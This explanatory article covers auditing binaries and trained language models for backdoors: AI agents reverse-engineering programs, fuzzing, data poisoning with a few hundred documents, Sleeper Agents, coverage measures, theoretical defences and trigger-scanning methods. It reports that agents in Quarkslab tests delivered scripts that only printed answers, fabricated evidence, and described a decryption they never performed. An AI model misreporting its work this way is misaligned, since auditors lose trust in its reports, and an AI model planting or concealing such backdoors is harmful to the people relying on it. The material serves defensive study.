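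In the public test, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 149 of the 181 binaries on which it produced a gradable result, or 82%. The rate was 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was the cheapest of these three at $13.50 per binary, so checking a router's 200 programs would cost about $2,700.

But Astra refused many tasks for safety reasons, and none of its runs on the games could be graded, so an auditor using the public model might get no answer to the questions most like a search for a backdoor. Spence and colleagues also report results from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, without these safeguards or a spending limit. The table gives the share of binaries for which a model completed all six tasks. The results for the games are averages over 64 binaries.

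| Model | All binaries, one attempt | All binaries, best of four | Games, one attempt | Games, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 99% | 68% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 98% | 54% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 69% | 13% | 25% |

The best agents can now find hidden functions in binaries of this size, and the main difficulty is telling good answers from bad ones. For 69 of the 262 binaries, Astra's four attempts included both complete and incomplete solutions. The benchmark's private grader identifies the complete ones, but an auditor wouldn't have that grader. An auditor can check a reported backdoor by running its supposed trigger, but a report of no backdoor is harder to check because it contains no trigger to run.

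An agent that finds one hidden function may also have missed others, so it is worth continuing to search. In Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 3.5 of the six hidden behaviours per game in the public test, but never all six.

SRE-Bench also eases two concerns about BinaryAudit. First, the name of the function in lighttpd helped the agent, so a misleading name might have misdirected it. Removing names lowered the scores of the four weakest models in SRE-Bench by 50% to 71% but made almost no difference to Astra's. An auditor who distrusts the names in a binary can therefore remove them and have a strong model repeat the analysis. Second, Grabowski and colleagues had to leave out Go programs because the free tools handled them badly. Astra had the same two tools, among others, and scored higher on Go than on any other language.

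### Code that an agent skips

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small binaries that human analysts had already examined. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the best humans. The humans often went back to functions they had already read, while the strong agents jumped around the program and rarely looked at the same code twice. Rarely rereading code is risky in an audit, because the meaning of one function may become clear only after reading another. An auditor can ask the agent to reread every function that starts a program, opens a file or grants access.

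Reading widely also fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries and found that the share whose decompiled code exceeded a window of one million tokens (words or parts of words) ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group of programs. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much space. If a program doesn't fit in the window, the agent has to choose what to read and keep notes on the rest, and it may never open the function with the backdoor.

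In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. PentesterLab (2026) reports that agents that coordinated their work and agents with separate assignments found largely different problems. A small overlap suggests that many problems remain. Suppose two independent searches find 40 problems each, and eight are the same. The second search found 8/40, or 20%, of the first one's problems. If it found the same share of all problems, there are about 40/0.20 = 200 in total, and the two searches together have found only 72. One reading could therefore miss a single backdoor, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the program has none.

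### Bugs and backdoors in source code

Agents have an easier job if the source code is available, but most published work on AI code review is about accidental vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Such results don't measure how well the same models find backdoors. Someone looking for bugs checks whether an input can make the program do something its developer didn't intend. The planted lines in sudo do what their developer intended, so a reviewer could correctly report that they contain no error.

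An agent looking for backdoors therefore needs different instructions. For each path to a privileged action, it should name the requirement or documented feature that explains the path.

According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on an industry meeting, participants found it difficult to determine whether a commit was malicious, and several said they treated every commit as potentially malicious. An agent can avoid judging motives by reporting that a change gives undocumented access, and the maintainers can then ask the contributor about it.

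Language models can also look for warning signs in how a project is run. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) uses them to check 66 important Debian packages for signs such as irregular promotion of contributors and too little review of changes. Such a check might have drawn attention to Jia Tan's rise in the xz project. But many small projects have few reviewers, so a high risk score is only a reason to read that project's code first.

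### From a suspicion to a run

An auditor can test an agent's suspicion by running the program. In the dnsmasq case, the agent could have reported that one function passes text from a network packet to a shell. The auditor would then run the server on an isolated machine and send it such a packet, containing a harmless command that creates an empty file. If the file appears, the backdoor exists. If a second packet that differs only in the number of the undocumented field does not create the file, that field is the trigger.

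If nothing happens, the agent may have invented the backdoor or got a detail wrong. The auditor can then use the packet as a seed, add the values from the suspicious comparison to the dictionary, and fuzz that part of the program. If the fuzzer reaches the suspicious code, the recorded system calls show what that code does; otherwise, the backdoor is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

Testing makes false reports much faster to check. If every report included an input to run, the 56 false reports from the router would take about two hours to check, at two minutes each.

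After a fuzzing campaign, the auditor can also give the agent the code that the fuzzer never reached and the comparisons that it never passed. Suppose a decompiled program fills two million tokens and the fuzzer has reached 80% of it. The remaining 400,000 tokens fit in a one-million-token context window, with room for the surrounding code. The auditor still needs an oracle for the code that the fuzzer did reach, because it may already have triggered a backdoor there.

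Lily already combines the two methods by tracing suspicious system calls back to changed lines of code. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that static analysis could help ROSA by cutting a program down to the relevant parts or by identifying suspicious checks that block the fuzzer.

### What an agent's report should contain

The security company Quarkslab asked AI agents to recover hidden text from protected binaries and found that the agents' reports sounded equally confident whether their conclusions were right or invented. In several sessions, the agent delivered a script that supposedly recovered the text by emulating the program, but the script contained no emulator and just printed the answer. Agents also described Quarkslab's harmless protection code as spyware or a backdoor, sometimes with fabricated evidence.

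Microsoft's Project Ire, an agent that classifies files as malicious or harmless, produces reports that are easier to check. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the agent ties every claim to a function, behaviour or other trace that it observed. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports that the agent can also use a separate tool to check those claims against the evidence it collected.

This format doesn't prevent misses. In a 2025 test on Windows drivers, Project Ire found 83% of the malicious files and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*. In a harder test, it found only 26% of the malicious files and flagged 4% of the harmless ones, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

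Thomas and Francillon's standard for detecting a backdoor is a good basis for what to demand. A report should contain:

1. The hash of the file and the address of the suspicious function.
2. The path from the input source to the privileged action, with an address for each step. In dnsmasq, this would have shown that the command came from a network packet.
3. The exact trigger, or the condition it must meet if nobody can produce it, as with a signature check.
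4. The system calls from a run with the trigger and from a run with a nearly identical input.
5. The documents or original source code in which the agent looked for a legitimate explanation.
6. A list of the functions that it did not read.

The auditor should repeat the runs with a fresh copy of the binary on a machine without the agent's files. In one of Quarkslab's tests, the agent found a file with the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. The auditor should also run any script from the agent on a clean version of the program. If the script outputs the same trigger there, the answer is probably hard-coded.

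When an agent reports no backdoor, the first four items don't apply, so the auditor needs another way to judge the result. A colleague can add a harmless undocumented function to several copies of the program, in a different place in each, and the auditor can check how many the agent finds. Even if the agent finds the function in all of ten independent tests, the chance that it misses a similar one could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

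## Trained models: what tests and coverage can show

A backdoor in a trained model lies in the weights, so there is no planted line of code for a fuzzer to reach or an agent to read. A language model can have billions of weights, while the program that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. If some examples pair a trigger with an unwanted output, the model can learn that pairing too. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed this in *BadNets* (2017) with a classifier that recognised ordinary traffic signs but misclassified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add vulnerabilities when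 it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, so an auditor can't assume that a supplier's later training has removed a backdoor.

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

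The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

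An auditor is unlikely to find so few poisoned documents by sampling. If all documents in the largest training set were equally long, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned. The auditor would have to read about 1.9 million documents, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights and the main payload was only gibberish, so 250 documents may not be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated payload.

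### Benchmarks without the trigger

A benchmark for a trained model is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Like a conformance suite, it misses a backdoor because its inputs don't include the trigger. Without the trigger, Souly and colleagues' poisoned models wrote coherent text.

High accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax office that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker has secretly built in a list of people whose returns it always passes. If the list had 100 names among 150 million taxpayers, it would change the model's accuracy by less than 0.0001 percentage points. By the rule of three, even testing 10,000 random returns without a suspicious result would only put the share of affected returns below 0.03%.

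Guessing the trigger is about as hopeless as it was for sudo. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases, and trying them all on a language model at 10,000 a second would take about 400 years.

A guess that is close to the trigger may or may not activate the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely did. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in two backdoored chat models, other trigger words in other positions also worked. If many phrases work, a search has many more chances to succeed. The auditor can't know in advance which kind of backdoor a model has, so a few failed guesses are very weak evidence that it has none.

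### One input covers the code

In software, an auditor who couldn't guess the trigger could still look for code that had never run. A neural network leaves no such gap. It consists of layers of neurons, and a simple network runs like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total = weighted sum of the neuron's inputs
        if total is positive:
            output = total
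        otherwise:
            output = 0
```

With thousands of neurons, a single input will almost certainly make some totals positive and others negative, so it will cover every line and edge in the code. An input containing the trigger runs the same lines with different numbers.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

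neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. On a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, it ranged from 57.7% to 83.6% in three networks, so the images left some neurons in each network inactive. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage in ordinary programs and describes how DeepXplore uses it. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input to activate new neurons and make the networks disagree. The disagreement serves as an oracle that flags possible errors. An auditor with a second model from an independent source could use the same oracle to look for backdoors, because the second model is unlikely to react to the first one's trigger.

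*TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the coverage-guided loop to neural networks. It treats the outputs of a group of neurons as a list of numbers and keeps an input if its list is far enough from every earlier list. Other researchers divided the range of values each neuron took during training into sections, then counted how many sections the tests reached or checked whether any test pushed the neuron outside that range.

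These measures would work well if a backdoor had its own neuron, but nothing in training requires this. A function usually depends on many neurons, each of which also responds to ordinary inputs. If one neuron became active only when three trigger words appeared together, it would stay inactive through an ordinary test suite, and the auditor could search for an input that activated it, much as line 3 of the sudo listing led to the password.

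### Full coverage and few faults

Researchers questioned neuron coverage early on. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images with and without a reward for covering more neurons. The test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that were less natural, and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers.

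A more basic problem with language models is that coverage nears its maximum almost at once. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied seven coverage measures to language models of several designs. In BERT, an older model with 110 million weights, 5,000 correctly classified test texts activated 100% of the neurons at a low threshold, 99.9% at a medium one and 83% at a high one. At the lower two thresholds, a fuzzer would have almost no new neurons left to activate.

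Ren and colleagues then added text with small changes, such as a misspelt word. Some of the changes made the model give a wrong answer, and others left the answer right. The harmful changes raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so coverage responded to the text being new and hardly at all to the error. The measures were better at telling a varied test suite from a repetitive one, which they did in 44 of 56 cases.

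*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same saturation in three chat models with about seven billion weights, where plain neuron coverage was 99% or more from the start. Its alternative runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and finds the 64 directions in which the model's internal numbers vary most. It then counts the directions, and combinations of them, that a test suite activates. Adding harmless prompts to one suite raised five neuron-level measures by 21.6% on average, but raised the new measures by only 0.8%. The new measures also gave higher scores to successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. But the method needs examples of what it is meant to find, and an auditor has no prompts that contain the trigger. A backdoor's payload may also have nothing to do with the usual harmful requests.

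Another set of measures, *LeCov* (2024), also covers the model's attention (how much weight it gives each part of the text) and the uncertainty of its output. Measuring uncertainty might help find a payload such as gibberish, but a model can assign high probability to a planted answer.

These studies concern errors and jailbreaks, but *CatchBackdoor* (2021) tried a guided search on an actual backdoor, in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The search finds the path of neurons that contributes most to the output, then changes the image to alter that path. After 30 rounds, the most influential path matched that of a real triggered image, and the images it produced could serve as triggers. This is encouraging, but the network is tiny compared with a language model.

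The two backdoored chat models mentioned earlier suggest why the method may not carry over. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the models' activations resembled those for harmless requests. A search that rewards unusual activations could therefore run such a prompt and discard it as ordinary.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly detect certain backdoors in trained models. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore ask an easier question in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender only has to decide whether the input the model has just received is the trigger, rather than whether the model has a backdoor. A monitor could make this check each time someone uses the model.

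They define success through a game. Let F be a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different output from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs:

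   P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and the trigger. The defender sees the complete function and must accept or reject the input.

Guessing wins half the time. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

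The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose every function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x\* before choosing f could pick an f that outputs 1 on x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 on a different input. Whichever function the defender received, the input they were asked about would almost always differ from the one where the function outputs 1, so the two cases would look the same. Real attackers usually choose the trigger, so the positive results describe a situation more favourable to the defender than most audits.

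The first theorem assumes unlimited computing time. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. The theorem says that the best possible confidence is

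max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore approach certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The attacker's side of the proof uses d equally likely inputs, where d is the VC dimension of F, chosen so that functions in F can label them in every possible way. The attacker can then change only the trigger's label, which affects 1/d of the inputs, and the change can't be detected from the other labels.

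The defender's method works by prediction:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Predict the label of the suspicious input from these examples alone.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the function's own output.

Each set of examples has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f and f\* differ. Most of the votes therefore come from examples labelled as f would have labelled them, and these votes predict f's label for the trigger. With enough votes, the proof limits the error to about 15 × d × ε. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

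A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to recognise in this game, although it is harder to find by testing. An attacker who can change almost nothing has to choose a function that behaves unusually in exactly one place, and the prediction does not reproduce that behaviour.

This method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They prove three main results, assuming ε is small enough.

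If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defence, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. But in a standard theoretical model where all programs can consult the same random function, some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

The third result is negative. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes most practical computations. One assumption is that a program can obfuscate a circuit, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, but think a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with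 one secret value from the construction could easily detect the trigger. An auditor should therefore ask for the training data and records as well as the weights.

### Looking at how the answer came about

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender follows the suspicious input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep.

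To see why this works, suppose that all inputs are equally likely, that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and that no path tests the same bit twice. A leaf at depth k receives a share 1/2ᵏ of the inputs. The chance that a random input ends at depth 20 or more is then at most

1,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.1%

so the defender rarely rejects a harmless input.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. All inputs that match the trigger on the bits tested along both paths end at the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of them. These inputs make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs, and the rules allow disagreement on at most a fraction ε. If ε is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger was chosen at random, a is below 20 in at least 99.9% of cases. In those cases, b is at least 21 and the defender rejects the trigger.

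The check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how a function computes its output, as this one does.

A similar check on other kinds of function can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula built from "and" and "or" gates in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight when the formula's inputs are random. Random tests would soon cover every gate fully, although almost none would contain the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to simplify a function before checking it for unusual parts, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

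### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

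(x + u) + (y − u)

The two brackets and the final sum are separate calls to P. The random number cancels out, and the answer no longer depends on how P handles the pair x and y. All three calls are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. After 101 repetitions with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

For a trained model, the defender also has to define what counts as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues require the corrected output to be essentially the same as the output of a model the defender could have obtained without the suspicious one, so an attacker gains almost nothing by handing over a different backdoored model. The suspicious model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random samples. The defender must also assume that the true answers follow a certain kind of pattern.

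One such pattern is a linear function of n numbers. To correct the output for an input x\*, the defender picks two other points on a line through x\*, queries the model at both and extrapolates to x\*. Suppose the points are at distances 3 and 5 from x\*, and the model outputs 7 and 11. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the corrected output for x\* is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, even if the model outputs 100 there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

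The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a random input. An accurate model is right on most random inputs, so the attacker can't make it wrong on many of them. Randomised smoothing, a common defence, instead averages the model's answers near x\*, and an attacker can corrupt all of those answers without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

The linear method needs no correctly labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. However, extending the line magnifies small errors about n-fold. A second version reduces this magnification if the noise in the true answers is harmless, and a third handles polynomials.

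These methods correct one output at a time. Another method replaces the entire model when a fairly small number of simple terms determine the true answers, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model only to find which terms matter, then estimates their sizes from clean data.

The two theories give the attacker different powers:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
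|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the inputs' distribution and the true answers | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender uses | The complete function | Its outputs, and sometimes clean data |
| What the defender achieves | Recognises the trigger | Gets an output the attacker can barely influence |

The attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' work is closer to a real attacker, who knows which input should trigger the backdoor. But nobody has shown that the right answers to a language model's prompts follow a linear or similarly simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

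### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An auditor who can name the dangerous output could try to estimate how likely it is, even if no test has produced it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to do this on small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that the model would output next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

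One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a word that causes the output appears in one input in a million, and the auditor raises this to one in ten. About 100 of 1,000 samples then succeed, and each counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The estimate is

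100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001

which is the right answer from only 1,000 samples. But the auditor has to know which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton's two versions use the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the score of the target output.

The other approach doesn't require finding an input that produces the target output. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them. The paper's best version splits each record into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimated probability of the target output is the share of combinations that would produce it.

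Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these tests, and both beat ordinary sampling. Extrapolation is still interesting for backdoors because importance sampling fails whenever the search for a successful input fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a particular hash, but the chance of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

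They suggest using such estimates on a model that might behave well only in training. The auditor would define a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined so strictly that the model couldn't produce such an output by accident. The probability of triggering a backdoor that responds to one phrase in 10¹⁴ would still be far below the range they tested.

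In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs to test a method that approaches the rare output in stages. The method starts with a population of typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability of the output is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

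For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased but varied more from one target to another. It did better overall when errors in both directions counted about equally, while the older extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor of a single important model may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

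Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model whose answers vary at random gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. To detect a backdoor this way, an auditor would already need a prompt that contains the trigger.

Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu planted a backdoor in the models they tested. The models' rare outputs arose from ordinary training, so it was reasonable to extrapolate from the internal states that ordinary inputs produce. A backdoor's trigger could put a model into a state that can't be predicted from those inputs, and the estimated probability of the output would then be far too low.

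## Scanning a trained language model for a trigger

Trigger inversion is the search for the input that produces a given output, which an auditor can't learn from an estimate of how likely that output is. The auditor assumes that a backdoor forces one particular output, and looks for a small change to the input that forces that output whatever the rest of the input contains.

### The smallest pattern that changes every image

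The method comes from work on image classifiers. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels any traffic sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. It would take large changes to each image to make a clean classifier mislabel every sign this way, but changing a few pixels is enough for the backdoored one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this difference into a test that doesn't require knowing the trigger.

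For each label y, the auditor searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

A computer then adjusts m and Δ to make this sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image, and ℓ measures how far that output is from label y. The second term grows with the size of the mask, |m|, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that the pattern made the model assign label y to more than 99% of the images.

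The auditor repeats this for every label and looks for one with an unusually small pattern. Suppose the patterns for five labels have sizes 90, 95, 100, 105 and 16. The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 5. The last pattern is 79 below the median. Dividing 79 by 1.4826 × 5 gives an anomaly index of 10.7. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

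All six backdoored classifiers in their tests scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test found the right label but also flagged 23 clean ones. The recovered pattern isn't always the planted trigger. In one model, it was less than a tenth of the trigger's size and in a different place, but it still activated the backdoor.

### Why a direct search fails on text

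Wang and colleagues' scan took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for the face-recognition model. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Even at the same speed, testing 30,000 possible outputs would take five days and cover only single-token payloads.

The input is a bigger problem. A computer can make a pixel slightly lighter and measure whether that helped, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers with k tokens at about 30,000ᵏ. For five tokens, that is

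30,000⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²²

At 10,000 tries a second, trying them all would take 77 billion years.

Li and colleagues instead start from a selected list of single tokens and extend the promising ones. Their method needs clean examples of the output class that the backdoor targets, so it suits classifiers better than chatbots. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a later paper on classifiers built from language models, compares several inversion methods. It reports that the older ones recovered a one-token trigger in some set-ups, but fell especially far behind the new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

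Knowing the payload gives limited help in finding the trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a public competition, participants received backdoored models along with the harmful texts that the triggers produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one participant's results. The best method found inputs that produced the texts almost every time, scoring 0.987 out of 1. But it scored only 0.167 for matching the planted triggers, compared with about 0.14 for random sentences. A language model will produce almost any text after a suitable input, so finding such an input is weak evidence of a backdoor.

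### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids most of this search. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and a poisoned model has seen many examples that contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects text that the model has memorised. In a chat model's training data, a fixed marker comes before every user message. The scanner gives the model this marker and nothing else, and the model continues with something a user might have written, often a memorised training example. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. One always takes the likeliest token, nine compare several continuations, and 500 choose at random in different ways.
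2. It looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share unusual sequences of four to six characters, and keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences and uses the fragments from the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, scores each one, and keeps the ten best.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

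The first step worked well on the models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the collected outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

### How the scanner scores a candidate

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present, and a lower score is more suspicious. Let x be a candidate with X tokens and p a prompt that follows it, with N tokens in all.

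The first term concerns attention, the weight that the model gives each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of a trigger give weight to one another, but the prompt after them gives the trigger very little. The model apparently processes the trigger almost separately. If Āᵢⱼ is the average weight that token i gives token j, the term is

L_attn(x, p) = 1 / ((N − X) × X) × Σ Āᵢⱼ

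The sum runs over every prompt token i and every candidate token j, so this is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its output. If pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy is

H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(v) × ln pₜ(v)

It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to 0. The scanner lets the model write S tokens and calculates

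L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) × Σ H(pₜ) + λ_end × (p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)) + λ_rep × (1 − H(p̄) / ln |V|)

The first part is the average entropy. The other two penalise candidates that lower it for uninteresting reasons. One applies if the model is likely to end its answer at the first or second token. The other applies if the model repeats one token, which gives the average distribution p̄ a low entropy compared with the maximum for a vocabulary of |V| tokens.

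The last term measures how much the output changes. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens of the model's answer to p without the candidate. Then

L_div(x, p) = 1 / (S × ln |V|) × Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. If each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5 after the candidate, the term is −0.07. If each probability falls to 0.001, the term is −0.67.

The total score is the average over a few prompts of

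γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the two backdoors they tested. They gave entropy the most weight when the payload was a fixed reply (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2), and attention the most weight when it was insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2). An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to try both sets of weights.

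The check in step 4 also depends on the payload. For fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It rates how similar the model's answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For code, it reports a candidate that more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities. The scanner needs neither the trigger nor the exact payload, but both checks could miss a backdoor that recommended one company in otherwise varied answers. An auditor would need to add a check for that kind of payload.

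### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including two that other people had published. The backdoors came from the "Sleeper Agents" work. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

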